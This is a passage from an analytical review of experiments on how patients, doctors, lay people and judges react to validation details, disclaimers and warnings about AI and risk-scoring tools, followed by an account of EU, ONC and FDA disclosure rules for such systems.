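Zhu and colleagues suggest that validation is too abstract for most patients to connect with their own care. They also think phrases such as "tested and evaluated" may have reassured people whichever version they read, especially because their own clinician had supposedly recommended the app.

Poor understanding could also explain the result. Zhu and colleagues argue against this because 84% of ratings agreed that the label was easy to understand, but elsewhere they say that laypeople may understand such terms poorly. People can find a label easy to read without knowing why an external test is better. A pilot asked four people to explain the labels in their own words, but the main survey didn't test understanding. The participants were also well educated (78% had at least a bachelor's degree), so the general public may find the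 distinction even harder.

### Why the effects are not on one scale

In the table, the 19.3 points for approval compare a label that mentions approval with one that doesn't, while the 2.8 points for validation compare two labels that both describe a test. The figures therefore don't show that patients care seven times as much about approval as about validation. Because every label described a test, the experiment can't show how much patients value knowing that one took place.

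Suppose 40% of people would trust an app whose label doesn't mention testing, 52% would trust it after an internal test, and 55% after an external one. A survey of these people would find that an external test raises trust by 15 percentage points when compared with no information, but by only 3 points when compared with an internal test.

As in the rash survey, the effect of performance depends on which levels the researchers compared. If they had compared 95% accuracy with 94%, they would probably have found almost no effect. Readers may also have taken the lack of any mention of approval as a bad sign, so part of the 19.3 points could be a penalty for seeming unapproved.

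There is a further problem with averaging. A better test should make people take the result more seriously, and the result may be bad. Suppose a patient expects apps of this kind to be right 80% of the time. She gives an internal test as much weight as that expectation, and an external test four times as much. Her estimate after reading the label would be:

| Accuracy on the label | After an internal test | After an external test | Effect of external validation |
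|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% | +3 points |
| 70% | 75% | 72% | −3 points |

External validation has no effect on her estimate when averaged over both figures, although she uses it sensibly every time. The gap between her estimates for the two apps is a better sign of whether she notices the quality of the test, and it grows from 10 points to 16 with external validation. This is the same distinction between strength and weight, and an average effect can't capture it. The survey's 2.8 points are also an average over high and low performance, so we can't tell from them whether patients took the performance figure more seriously when it came from an external test. They may only have treated "external" as a mildly attractive feature.

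### Following a model before learning how good it is

Doctors might tell strong validation from weak better than patients do, since medical training teaches them to judge evidence. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) gave 32 physicians two conflicting sources and revealed the quality of one late.

Each physician chose between two treatments, "red" and "blue", for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They made their first choice after reading results from a randomized trial, which always favoured red. They then saw an AI model's predictions for the particular patient and chose again. Finally, they read whether the model's training data included similar patients and how well the model had done in external validation, and chose a third time. The researchers had made up both the trial results and the model's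 predictions, so nobody could recognise them.

For six of the patients, the model predicted no survival benefit from red. In five of these cases, between 18 and 28 of the 32 physicians switched to blue as soon as they saw the prediction, before they knew anything about how the model had been trained or tested. In one case, 21 of them switched even though the trial had included patients like this one.

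Hussain and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias, the habit of deferring uncritically to a machine. That may be too strong, because the experiment withheld information about the model's quality until the physicians had chosen, and they couldn't postpone the decision or ask for more information. One of the six physicians interviewed afterwards reported being confident in the prediction "if I take it at face value, assume it's a perfect model". The screen also labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the predictions "Patient Level", which may have made the model seem more relevant.

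The third choice is better evidence of whether quality matters. For one patient, 23 physicians had switched to blue because of the model. They then learned that the model's training data had included nobody similar, and only 3 of the 32 changed their choice, though their confidence fell. Across the experiment, physicians became less confident in their choices when the model had not learned from similar patients, and usually more confident when it had. Their reported confidence changed more readily than their choices, as is generally the case with trust and reliance.

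Keeping the model's choice was not clearly a mistake, though. That patient was too ill to have qualified for the trial, so the trial was no safer a guide than the model. The information about quality was also mixed. It included good results from external validation, which two of the interviewed physicians gave as a reason not to worry about the training data. One called the warning "a disclaimer and not a big deal since it had good performance".

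Their argument is only partly right. This patient had kidney disease, and good overall results could hide poor ones for patients with that condition.

In another case, where the model predicted no survival benefit from red but worse side effects from blue, 9 of the 32 physicians changed treatment after reading about the model's quality. This result did not meet the strict significance threshold the researchers set to account for their many tests, but it suggests that information about quality can change a decision when the choice is close.

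For three of the patients, physicians also learned the result of a "replication experiment", which tested whether the model could reproduce the trial's findings using the records of patients similar to those in the trial. Physicians' confidence rose when they read that the model had passed and fell when they read that it had failed, although the changes were clear for only one of the three patients. Yet 20 of the 32 physicians could not correctly describe the experiment when asked.

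People can respond in the right direction to a test they don't understand, because "successful" and "failed" are easy to understand. The danger is that a much weaker test described as "successful" might have reassured these physicians just as much. The experiment didn't include a weaker test, so it can't show whether they would have noticed the difference.

Only 32 physicians took part, 11% of those invited. All were 40 or younger, and 29 were still in training. More experienced doctors might put more faith in the trial.

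### When doctors simply read more

A larger experiment, *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), varied how much 420 US primary care physicians read about an AI tool. Each physician first read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and judged whether she was a good candidate for an antidepressant or for a formal ADHD assessment. They then read either a short or a long description of the tool, saw its recommendation, and made a final decision.

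In the experiment's protocol, *Understanding Physician’s Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, Kim (2024) predicted that the longer description would improve attitudes to the AI among physicians experienced with such systems, and would have no effect or a negative one among the rest. Ryan and colleagues report that the length of the description made no difference to decisions, but they give no estimate, so it isn't clear how large an effect they could have missed.

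What the AI recommended mattered much more. When it recommended treatment or referral, 67% of the physicians who had not considered the patient a good candidate changed their decision. When it recommended doing nothing, 22% of those who had considered her a good candidate changed theirs. Ryan and colleagues suggest that doctors may fear being sued if they ignore a recommendation to act. But the recommendations to act also came with higher certainty, so the physicians may have been responding to that.

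The 67% probably overstates how many physicians gave up a firm opinion. The protocol grouped physicians who neither agreed nor disagreed that the patient was a good candidate with those who disagreed. If the final analysis did the same, some of those who "changed" had been undecided. This would also help explain why 18% of that group decided to treat or refer even when the AI recommended against it.

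The experiment is weak evidence about validation because a longer description doesn't necessarily describe better evidence. The average could also stay the same if the longer description made some physicians more confident in the tool and others more sceptical. The result does suggest that developers can't expect to change physicians' decisions just by writing more.

### What radiologists say they want

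When researchers ask doctors directly why they trust an AI program, the most common answer is evidence of its performance. Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology*, surveyed radiologists who used BoneXpert, a program that estimates the maturity of a child's bones from a hand X-ray. Of the 97 who responded, 69 (71%) chose its performance data and publications as one of the most important reasons to trust it. Regulatory approval came next at 48%, followed by the program's rejection of images it can't read reliably, at 46%.

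These are opinions from a group likely to be favourable. All the respondents were customers, only a third of those invited answered, and two of the paper's four authors worked for the company that makes the program. The survey option also read "good performance data and the 20 peer-reviewed publications documenting these data", so a radiologist could have picked it for the good results, the 20 publications, or both.

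The survey's limited data on behaviour don't show that evidence led to reliance. Among radiologists who let the program take over bone-age rating completely, 75% picked the performance data as a source of trust, compared with 69% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The only clear difference was in departments' own validation, which was a source of trust for 6% of those who had handed over the task and 20% of those who hadn't. Perhaps departments careful enough to validate the program themselves also keep checking the images.

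### Doctors reading about drug trials

A 2012 experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues better tests whether experts notice the quality of evidence, though it involved drugs instead of AI. In it, 269 US internists each read three short summaries of trials of hypothetical drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. One trial had high rigour, one medium and one low. The levels differed in randomization, blinding, sample size, dropout, length of follow-up and the outcomes measured, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012).

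All the trials showed benefits of similar size, according to Science-Based Medicine's account of the experiment. This avoids averaging over good and bad results. If every trial shows a benefit, a more rigorous trial should always make a doctor more willing to prescribe the drug.

The internists recognised which trials were more rigorous. They were most willing to prescribe a drug after a high-rigour trial, less willing after a medium-rigour one, and least willing after a low-rigour one. So people with the right training can tell strong evidence from weak and let the difference affect their decisions, at least hypothetical ones.

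The internists' task was easier than judging an AI system's validation for several reasons. Internists are trained to read trial summaries and read them throughout their careers. Each internist saw all three levels of rigour, so the contrast was hard to miss. The weak trials also had several weaknesses at once, whereas descriptions of a retrospective and a prospective test of an AI system could differ by a single word.

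The summaries also varied in the funding source they listed: a drug company with financial ties to the lead author, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, a US government agency), or none. Compared with no listed source, company funding lowered the odds that an internist was willing to prescribe the drug by about a third, however rigorous the trial was. The reduction was larger when compared with NIH funding.

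Whether this discount is sensible depends on what a summary leaves out. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that a reader can't see whether a company withheld data or left worse trial results unpublished. If companies do this more often than other funders, doctors should trust company-funded trials less, although nobody knows by how much. The same applies to a developer that reports only the best of twenty models, since who ran the test may be the reader's only clue to the problem.

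Later experiments did not find the same response to funding. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomized study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing company funding didn't affect how reliable or relevant they considered a trial of an invented antipsychotic, though they were more critical of the trial when its result was positive. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. Part of the difference may be that Kesselheim and colleagues' internists paid more attention to funding because they knew the study was about it, as NEJM reports. However, the invitation had described the study as one of prescribing decisions.

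### Explaining why some evidence is weak

People without medical training can also choose better-supported drugs more often if someone explains the difference between strong and weak evidence. In a national randomized trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin tested brief explanations of two weaknesses in drug evidence (*The Drug Facts Box*, 2013).

One weakness was the use of surrogate outcomes, which are measurements that stand in for what patients care about. For example, a drug can lower cholesterol without preventing heart attacks. Participants chose between a drug that had reduced heart attacks and one that had only reduced cholesterol. Among those who read an explanation, 71% chose the drug that had reduced heart attacks, compared with 59% of those who didn't. The other weakness was the shorter safety record of new drugs. When an old and a new drug were equally effective, 53%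 of those who read an explanation chose the old one, compared with 34% of those who didn't.

The effects of 12 and 19 points are substantial for a few sentences of explanation, but nearly half of the people who read about the risks of new drugs still didn't choose the old one. Explanations that told people what to do worked no better than ones that didn't, according to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*. The choices were hypothetical, a limitation mentioned in Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011).

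People may need the explanation because they assume that approval already shows a drug works well. In the same trial, 39% of participants believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs (Henry, 2011, *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*). Someone who believes this has little reason to ask what kind of evidence supports a drug. The same belief about medical AI could explain why the patients who compared smartwatch apps cared much more about approval than about the type of validation.

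A label for an AI system could explain its evidence in the same way. The phrase "externally validated" could be replaced with a statement that the maker tested the system at hospitals that supplied no training data, and that systems often do worse there than at hospitals that did. A standard table could also have a row for each kind of test, left empty if that test wasn't done. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review of research on drug information, suggests that showing such gaps could make a source more credible. However, the drug trial explained differences that most people can grasp at once, such as the difference between a blood test and a heart attack. It takes more effort to see why a test on last year's patients might overstate how well a system works.

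### The same figure from a different test

None of these experiments keeps the accuracy figure fixed and changes only whether the test was retrospective or prospective. The smartwatch survey comes close, but it compared internal with external tests, and either kind can be retrospective. The cancer experiment varied the training data and the result of a replication test. The drug trials varied many features at once.

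The missing experiment would be simple to run. All participants would judge the same cases with the same advice. Half would read that the program was right on 73% of archived cases, and the other half that it was right on 73% of new cases as they came in. Researchers would compare the two groups' switch fractions.

The choice of accuracy figure would affect whether the type of test should change what people do. Suppose participants are right 70% of the time, know nothing else about the cases, and expect a program to do 5 points worse on new cases than on old records. If one group reads that a program scored 90% in a retrospective test and another reads that it scored 90% in a prospective test, they should expect 85% and 90% accuracy on new cases. Both figures are above 70%, so it would be sensible for the two groups to switch to the program equally often. If the reported score is 73%, they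 should expect 68% and 73%, so only the group that read about the prospective test should switch.

Even so, if people's switch fractions had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. They would also need to check whether participants knew what the two kinds of test were, and perhaps give some of them a short explanation. If the explanation increased the difference between the groups, the problem would be that people don't know why the type of test matters. If it didn't, they may know but still not take it into account.

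## Warnings about a system's limits

The closest thing to this missing experiment comes from criminal law. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges who use a certain risk score must be warned that nobody had validated it on people from Wisconsin. Researchers later tested whether the court's warnings change decisions.

### What the Wisconsin court ordered

COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to estimate how likely the defendant is to commit another crime. Its report shows three bars, each on a scale from one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending.

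Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent, scored high on all three. The trial judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation. ProPublica reported that Loomis got six years in prison, plus two and a half for violating his parole. He appealed, partly because he couldn't check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret. An expert witness had told the trial court that judges didn't know whether COMPAS compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

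Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, in *State v. Loomis* (2016), wrote the opinion rejecting his appeal. Judges could consider the scores, but not as the deciding factor in whether someone could live safely under supervision in the community. Any presentence report containing a COMPAS score also had to include four cautions about its accuracy:

- Northpointe treats COMPAS as proprietary and does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
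- The scores compare defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk.
- Users of such tools must constantly monitor them and adjust them to changing populations.

The caution about Wisconsin is a real example of "not validated on your population". Bradley's opinion also reports results from other states. New York had tested COMPAS and found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 study in California found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among that state's offenders. A 2010 study in California found that the general scale reached 0.70 (presumably the AUROC), a conventional standard, while the violence scale fell below it. The required cautions include none of these results, so a judge who reads only the cautions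 sees no accuracy figure from any state.

She also doesn't learn which way to adjust. Suppose 60% of people in the national sample with a score of eight commit another crime. In Wisconsin the share could be 45% or 70%, and without a local study she can't tell which. If she thinks both are about equally likely, her best estimate is still close to 60%, so she has little reason to decide differently.

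Bradley expected the cautions to help courts judge how accurate the scores were and how much weight to give them. According to an article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, the court gave no indication that anyone had tested whether the cautions would help.

### Fifty defendants with known outcomes

In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants saw machine predictions for defendants in fifty past cases and decided whether to grant bail. The researchers knew which defendants had gone on to commit another crime within two years.

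The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, and how confident they were, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. The researchers then tried several variations, which Max Planck Law's summary of the experiment describes:

| What the researchers changed | Effect of the warnings on bail decisions |
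|---|---|
| Wrote the warnings in plain language | none detected |
| Added that the machine's predictions had low accuracy | none detected |
| Showed the prediction from the start, with no first decision before it | none detected |
| Included more defendants who committed violent crimes | none detected |
| Gave feedback and paid people for correct answers | small and only weakly significant |
| Did both and added strong graphical warnings | people followed the advice less, especially when it was closer to the truth |

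Estimates can change without affecting decisions. Someone who refuses bail whenever she thinks reoffending is more likely than not will still refuse it if a warning lowers her estimate from 75% to 60%. Across fifty cases, though, large changes in estimates would alter some decisions, so the changes were probably modest.

The plain-language result suggests that legal wording wasn't the main problem. Similarly, analogies didn't help people use an accuracy figure for loan decisions. The low-accuracy result is harder to judge, because following an inaccurate machine can still make sense for people who are even less accurate themselves.

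Participants may also have relied on the advice too little for the warnings to make much difference. In an earlier experiment on bail, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) found that machine advice had only a small effect on lay people's predictions.

The version with graphical warnings reduced reliance, but in the wrong cases. As an invented example, suppose a person and a machine disagree about 100 defendants, and the machine is right about 60 of them. If the person follows the machine half the time, regardless of whether it is right, she gets 50 cases right. If a warning makes her follow it in only 40 cases, again regardless of whether it is right, she gets 48 right. But if those 40 cases include 21 of the 60 where the machine is right and 19 of the 40 where it is wrong, she gets only 42 right. Of the eight cases she loses, two come from following the machine less often and six from rejecting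 it more often when it is right.

It isn't clear why this happened. Perhaps people who had just seen the machine make mistakes fell back on their own impressions, which misled them most in the cases where the machine could have helped. This version also included the feedback and the payments, so the result can't be attributed to the pictures alone. But the court's cautions, except perhaps the one about minority offenders, wouldn't help a reader tell a good prediction from a bad one.

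### One sentence about race

The article in *Communications of the ACM* also describes an experiment with part of the court's warning. Researchers recruited 225 people on Mechanical Turk, divided them into three groups of 75, and showed them profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. One group saw only the profiles, another also saw the COMPAS scores, and the third saw the profiles and scores with an advisory. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and earned a $2 bonus if more than 65% of their predictions were right.

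People were right 54.2% of the time with no score, 51.0% with the score, and 53.5% with the score and the advisory. All these differences could be due to chance. When researchers asked people how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the advisory.

This experiment provides little evidence about validation warnings. Its one-sentence advisory repeated the court's caution that the scores might disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk, but didn't mention the lack of a Wisconsin validation study. The profiles stated each defendant's race, so a sensible reader might give high scores less weight for Black defendants. Researchers would have to compare ratings of Black and white defendants with and without the advisory to detect this, because average accuracy over all 40 defendants can't show it.

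Accuracy is also an insensitive measure of reliance on this task. COMPAS was right 65% of the time, so a typical participant who went from never following it to always following it would become only about 11 percentage points more accurate. If the advisory lowered the switch fraction by 10 points, accuracy would change by about one point. That is within the comparison's margin of error, which was about 3.4 points either way, judging from the published significance test.

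Measuring accuracy alone can miss a system's influence on people, as a second experiment in the article shows. The researchers showed the same defendants to new participants but lowered every COMPAS score by three points for one group and raised it by three for the other, within the limits of the scale. The group shown lowered scores gave defendants an average risk rating of 3.88, while the group shown raised scores gave 5.96. The scores strongly influenced people's ratings, even though they had made no detectable difference to accuracy in the first experiment.

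### Disclaimers on chatbots

Most people are more likely to see a warning under a chatbot's answer than in a presentence report. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested the warning ChatGPT was using at the time: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

In the first experiment, 603 US adults read an article. Most read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written most of that article. Some readers saw the disclaimer after the article. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI tools reproduce human biases and sometimes make false claims. Everyone then rated their agreement with statements about the theory and their trust in AI-generated information.

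The disclaimer made no detectable difference to readers' trust in AI-generated information or to their opinions about the theory. The longer passage lowered trust, but readers' opinions moved as far towards the article as they did without a warning. This is another case where trust and behaviour did not change together, although agreeing with a statement is not quite the same as following advice. With only about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed small effects. The evidence that the disclaimer has no effect is particularly weak for trust.

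A second experiment, with 620 people, added a correction after the article. It stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence. Readers who got both a long advance warning and the correction had opinions that weren't detectably different from those of people who had never read the arguments. The advance warning alone again had no clear effect, but the correction wasn't significantly better than the warning in a direct comparison.

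The warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes appears under good and bad answers alike, so it can't help a reader judge the article in front of her. The correction, by contrast, was about that particular article.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found a better result for a disclaimer. They asked 400 Americans to answer two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice at random, so it was wrong on the logic questions half the time. For some participants, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem.

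On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder were better at telling good advice from bad. They switched to right answers more often and to wrong answers less often than people who didn't see it, and the ratio of the two rates was significantly higher. On the jars, the reminder made people give the advice less weight, but it didn't make them better at choosing when to follow it.

The reminder may have worked on the logic questions because people who doubted an argument could reread the question and check each step. In the bean task, they couldn't count the beans hidden behind others. The result could also plausibly be due to chance, because each person answered only two logic questions, the researchers tested three kinds of intervention on both tasks, and the reminder didn't significantly improve final accuracy on either. Bo and colleagues warn that a fixed disclaimer may stop working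 once people have seen it many times.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews this literature and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures researchers have tried. In one experiment it covers, Kıyak and colleagues found that ChatGPT's standard warning made no difference to how medical students used its diagnostic advice. More specific information looks more promising. Cabrera and colleagues told users where an AI system tended to fail, and this improved their reliance on the system in three tasks.

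Features of the answer itself can also reduce overreliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or the explanations contradicted themselves. Explanations with neither feature made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. Unlike a general disclaimer, a source gives the user something to check.

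### Why a warning may change so little

The simplest explanation is that people don't read warnings. The *Communications of the ACM* paper favours this explanation, since earlier work shows that people often skim disclaimers. It might also explain why a stronger visual warning had an effect when the court's text did not. But it can't fully explain the bail experiment, because the court's warnings did change people's estimates and confidence.

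Getting people to notice a warning may not be enough, because they can misinterpret it. In a small survey reported in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), some people took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits.

Anchoring is another possibility. People who see a number tend to start from it and adjust too little, even when they have reason to doubt it. A judge who reads "eight out of ten" and then learns that nobody has validated the scale locally may still start from eight. The experiment with raised and lowered scores shows how strong this effect can be, but none of its participants received a warning, so it can't show whether a warning would weaken the effect.

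I find the lack of an instruction more convincing.

A judge who reads the court's cautions learns four reasons to doubt a risk score, but not how far to adjust it, in which direction, or for which defendants. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections gives its own staff slightly more guidance. According to Bradley's opinion, the department expects them to disagree with a risk score in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool doesn't take into account.

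Evidence from real courts suggests that judges do respond when they know what action to take. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. The Minneapolis Fed explains that a recommendation, unlike a prediction, links a level of risk to an action, such as setting money bail for one group and not for another.

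A warning that instructs judges to discount a high score may not work as well as a recommendation. Albright's results fit the idea that judges follow a recommendation partly because it protects them from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. An instruction to discount a high score would not offer that protection, and a judge who followed it and released someone dangerous might feel more exposed to blame.

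### From lay people to judges

None of the experiments with warnings tested judges. Jury experience makes participants more familiar with courts, but setting bail is a judge's job, and the Loomis case was about sentencing, where the chance of another crime is only one consideration. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) points out that lay participants in such studies, unlike experts, make only predictions, not decisions.

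Judges might make better use of a warning, because they have more information about each defendant, have to give reasons, and can hear lawyers argue about what a missing validation study means. But a judge in Wisconsin would see the same cautions in every report with a COMPAS score, and might soon stop reading them. Legal training also doesn't seem to prevent anchoring. In a 2006 experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, legal professionals rolled loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number proposed eight months on average, compared with five for those who rolled a low number.

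It would also be hard to tell whether a judge had obeyed the court's main restriction, that the score must not be the deciding factor. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely. Loomis's trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but no one, including him, could check, because he had already seen the score.

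## What the law makes developers disclose

The Wisconsin court's cautions bind the officials who write presentence reports, not the company that makes the risk score. Developers' duties come from other laws, mainly on product safety, medicine and advertising. Most of these laws require a developer to state how accurate its system is, or at least to have evidence for any figure it advertises. Almost none require it to disclose whether the figure comes from old records or new cases. The clearest exception is a rule for American investment advisers, which applies to any investment strategy, whether or not it uses AI.

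### Instructions for high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, and AI in a product they cover is generally high-risk if an outside body has to assess the product before sale. A program that scores loan applicants would come under Annex III, and the program that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia would come under Annex I.

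The company that makes the system, which the act calls the provider, must supply instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the current text. Among other things, the instructions must contain:

- the level of accuracy, with its metrics, that the provider has tested and validated and that deployers can expect
- any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level
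- when appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups of people
- when appropriate, relevant information about the training, validation and testing data

Article 15 also requires the system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a number. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025) describes the act's breadth as a central difficulty, because the same requirements have to fit very different technologies and uses.

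The duty to state the metric is useful. The label for the invented smartwatch app listed "84% accuracy" when the figure was a positive predictive value, and a provider would presumably have to use the correct term. But Article 13 doesn't make the provider state whether a test was retrospective or prospective, or internal or external. A hospital could read that the X-ray program is 90% accurate without learning that every X-ray in the test came from an archive.

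The phrase about the accuracy that deployers can expect might close part of this gap. Suppose the program scored 90% on archived X-rays and 86% in a silent run on new patients. A provider that reported only the 90% would struggle to argue that a hospital could expect that accuracy. But a provider that never did the silent run wouldn't know about the drop, so on this reading only the more careful provider has to report the lower figure.

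Regulators can find out more than deployers. Annex IV requires the provider to keep technical documentation that describes its validation and testing procedures and the data it used, with dated and signed test reports. An inspector could probably tell from this documentation whether a test was prospective. The provider has to show it to the authorities on request, but Article 13 doesn't entitle the hospital to see it. The patient or loan applicant doesn't even get the instructions, since they are for the deployer.

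National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of these duties. They can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

None of this applies yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them six days before the deadline. The amending law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems (National Law Review) and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). A hospital that buys the X-ray program today therefore has no right to these instructions under the AI Act, though EU medical device law has its own requirements.

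The amendment changed the dates but apparently not the wording of Article 13, since the European Commission marks amended passages and there are no marks in that article. The rules that will apply to medical devices in 2028 could still change. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the Commission will be able to limit the AI Act's application where a product law already has similar requirements.

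### The label for predictive tools in American hospitals

An American rule on hospital software went further and made developers report internal and external validation separately. It will end on 28 December 2026.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, issued the rule, HTI-1. ONC runs a certification program for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programs. From January 2025, developers of certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training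 data, how the developer validated it and how well it performed.

The attributes on validation were unusually specific. The developer had to report separately how valid the tool's output was on test data from the same source as the training data and on data from a different source. Other attributes covered who ran the external test, how they ran it, and which patients the data represented. There were also fields for the tool's performance on local data and for studies of its effect on outcomes such as deaths or length of stay.

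A developer without an external test could still get its software certified, but the software had to indicate that the information wasn't available. A hospital comparing two sepsis tools would have seen that one lacked this information, instead of having to notice that a brochure left it out. However, no attribute directly required developers to state whether a test was retrospective or prospective, so a developer could have filled in the external items with a test on another hospital's archived data.

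According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, developers had to fill in the attributes only for tools they supplied as part of their certified product. If a hospital bought a sepsis tool from another company and connected it to the same records, the record software's developer didn't have to describe it, even if its alerts appeared on the same screen. Hospitals could also let only a small group of staff see the attributes, so a nurse who received the alerts might not have been able to see that information.

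Developers had to keep the attributes up to date to stay certified, and ONC could itself review a product if it suspected a problem. A developer that lost its certification would have had trouble selling to hospitals that needed certified software for Medicare.

In December 2025 the office, then known as ASTP/ONC, proposed to remove the attributes along with a duty to manage the tools' risks. ASTP/ONC (2025) gave several reasons:

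- It had no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute. Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background.
- In HTI-1 it had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis prediction alone, and it had found no evidence that the rule was helping hospitals choose or use AI better.
- Many technology companies sold similar tools outside the certification program and had no such duties.
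- The president had revoked the executive orders on AI and racial equity that HTI-1 cited, and a new order called for the removal of barriers to AI development.

The attributes had been available for less than a year when the office wrote this.

Most commenters on the label opposed removing it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that its real readers were the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety, not clinicians at the bedside. WEDI, a health IT industry group, wrote in its *Comment Letter HTI 5 NPRM* that physicians had told it the decision support requirement was valuable.

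ONC removed the source attributes and risk management duties anyway. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared in October 2026. ONC scaled back its wider overhaul of the certification program, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, but it removed these duties in full, as Pennic (2026) describes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The $1.55 billion is ONC's estimate of the savings from the whole rule, which drops 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, not just from removing the AI label.

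GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule by Congress's auditor, gives the rule's effective date as 28 December 2026. The duty is therefore still law in early December, with about three weeks left. After that, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in its purchase contract.

### Labels and public summaries for medical devices

ONC argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But Nonalgorithmic points out that the FDA's device review doesn't cover many of the tools in hospital record software. The FDA does review programs that analyse X-rays, because they are medical devices.

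Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker must either provide a summary for the FDA to publish or promise to send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks. If the finding of equivalence relied on clinical tests, the summary must briefly describe them, including the people tested where applicable.

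The regulation on these summaries doesn't require makers to say whether a study was retrospective or prospective. Windecker and colleagues found that makers left this out for about half of the devices with a clinical study.

The FDA also sets binding rules for particular types of device. Its regulation for software that flags urgent scans for a radiologist requires the labelling to include a detailed summary of the performance tests, including the methods, data characteristics and results. A maker that tested its software on archived scans could hardly describe its methods in detail without revealing this. But the regulation doesn't require a separate statement that the scans were archived, so a buyer may have to infer it from a sentence such as "images were obtained from three hospitals between 2018 and 2020".

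In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in general, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that labelling describe the data used to develop and test the model, its performance, its known limitations and any plans to monitor it. It also includes an example of a model card, a short standard description of a model that makers could put in their labelling and public summary. FDA guidance doesn't bind makers, who can meet the underlying legal requirements in other ways.

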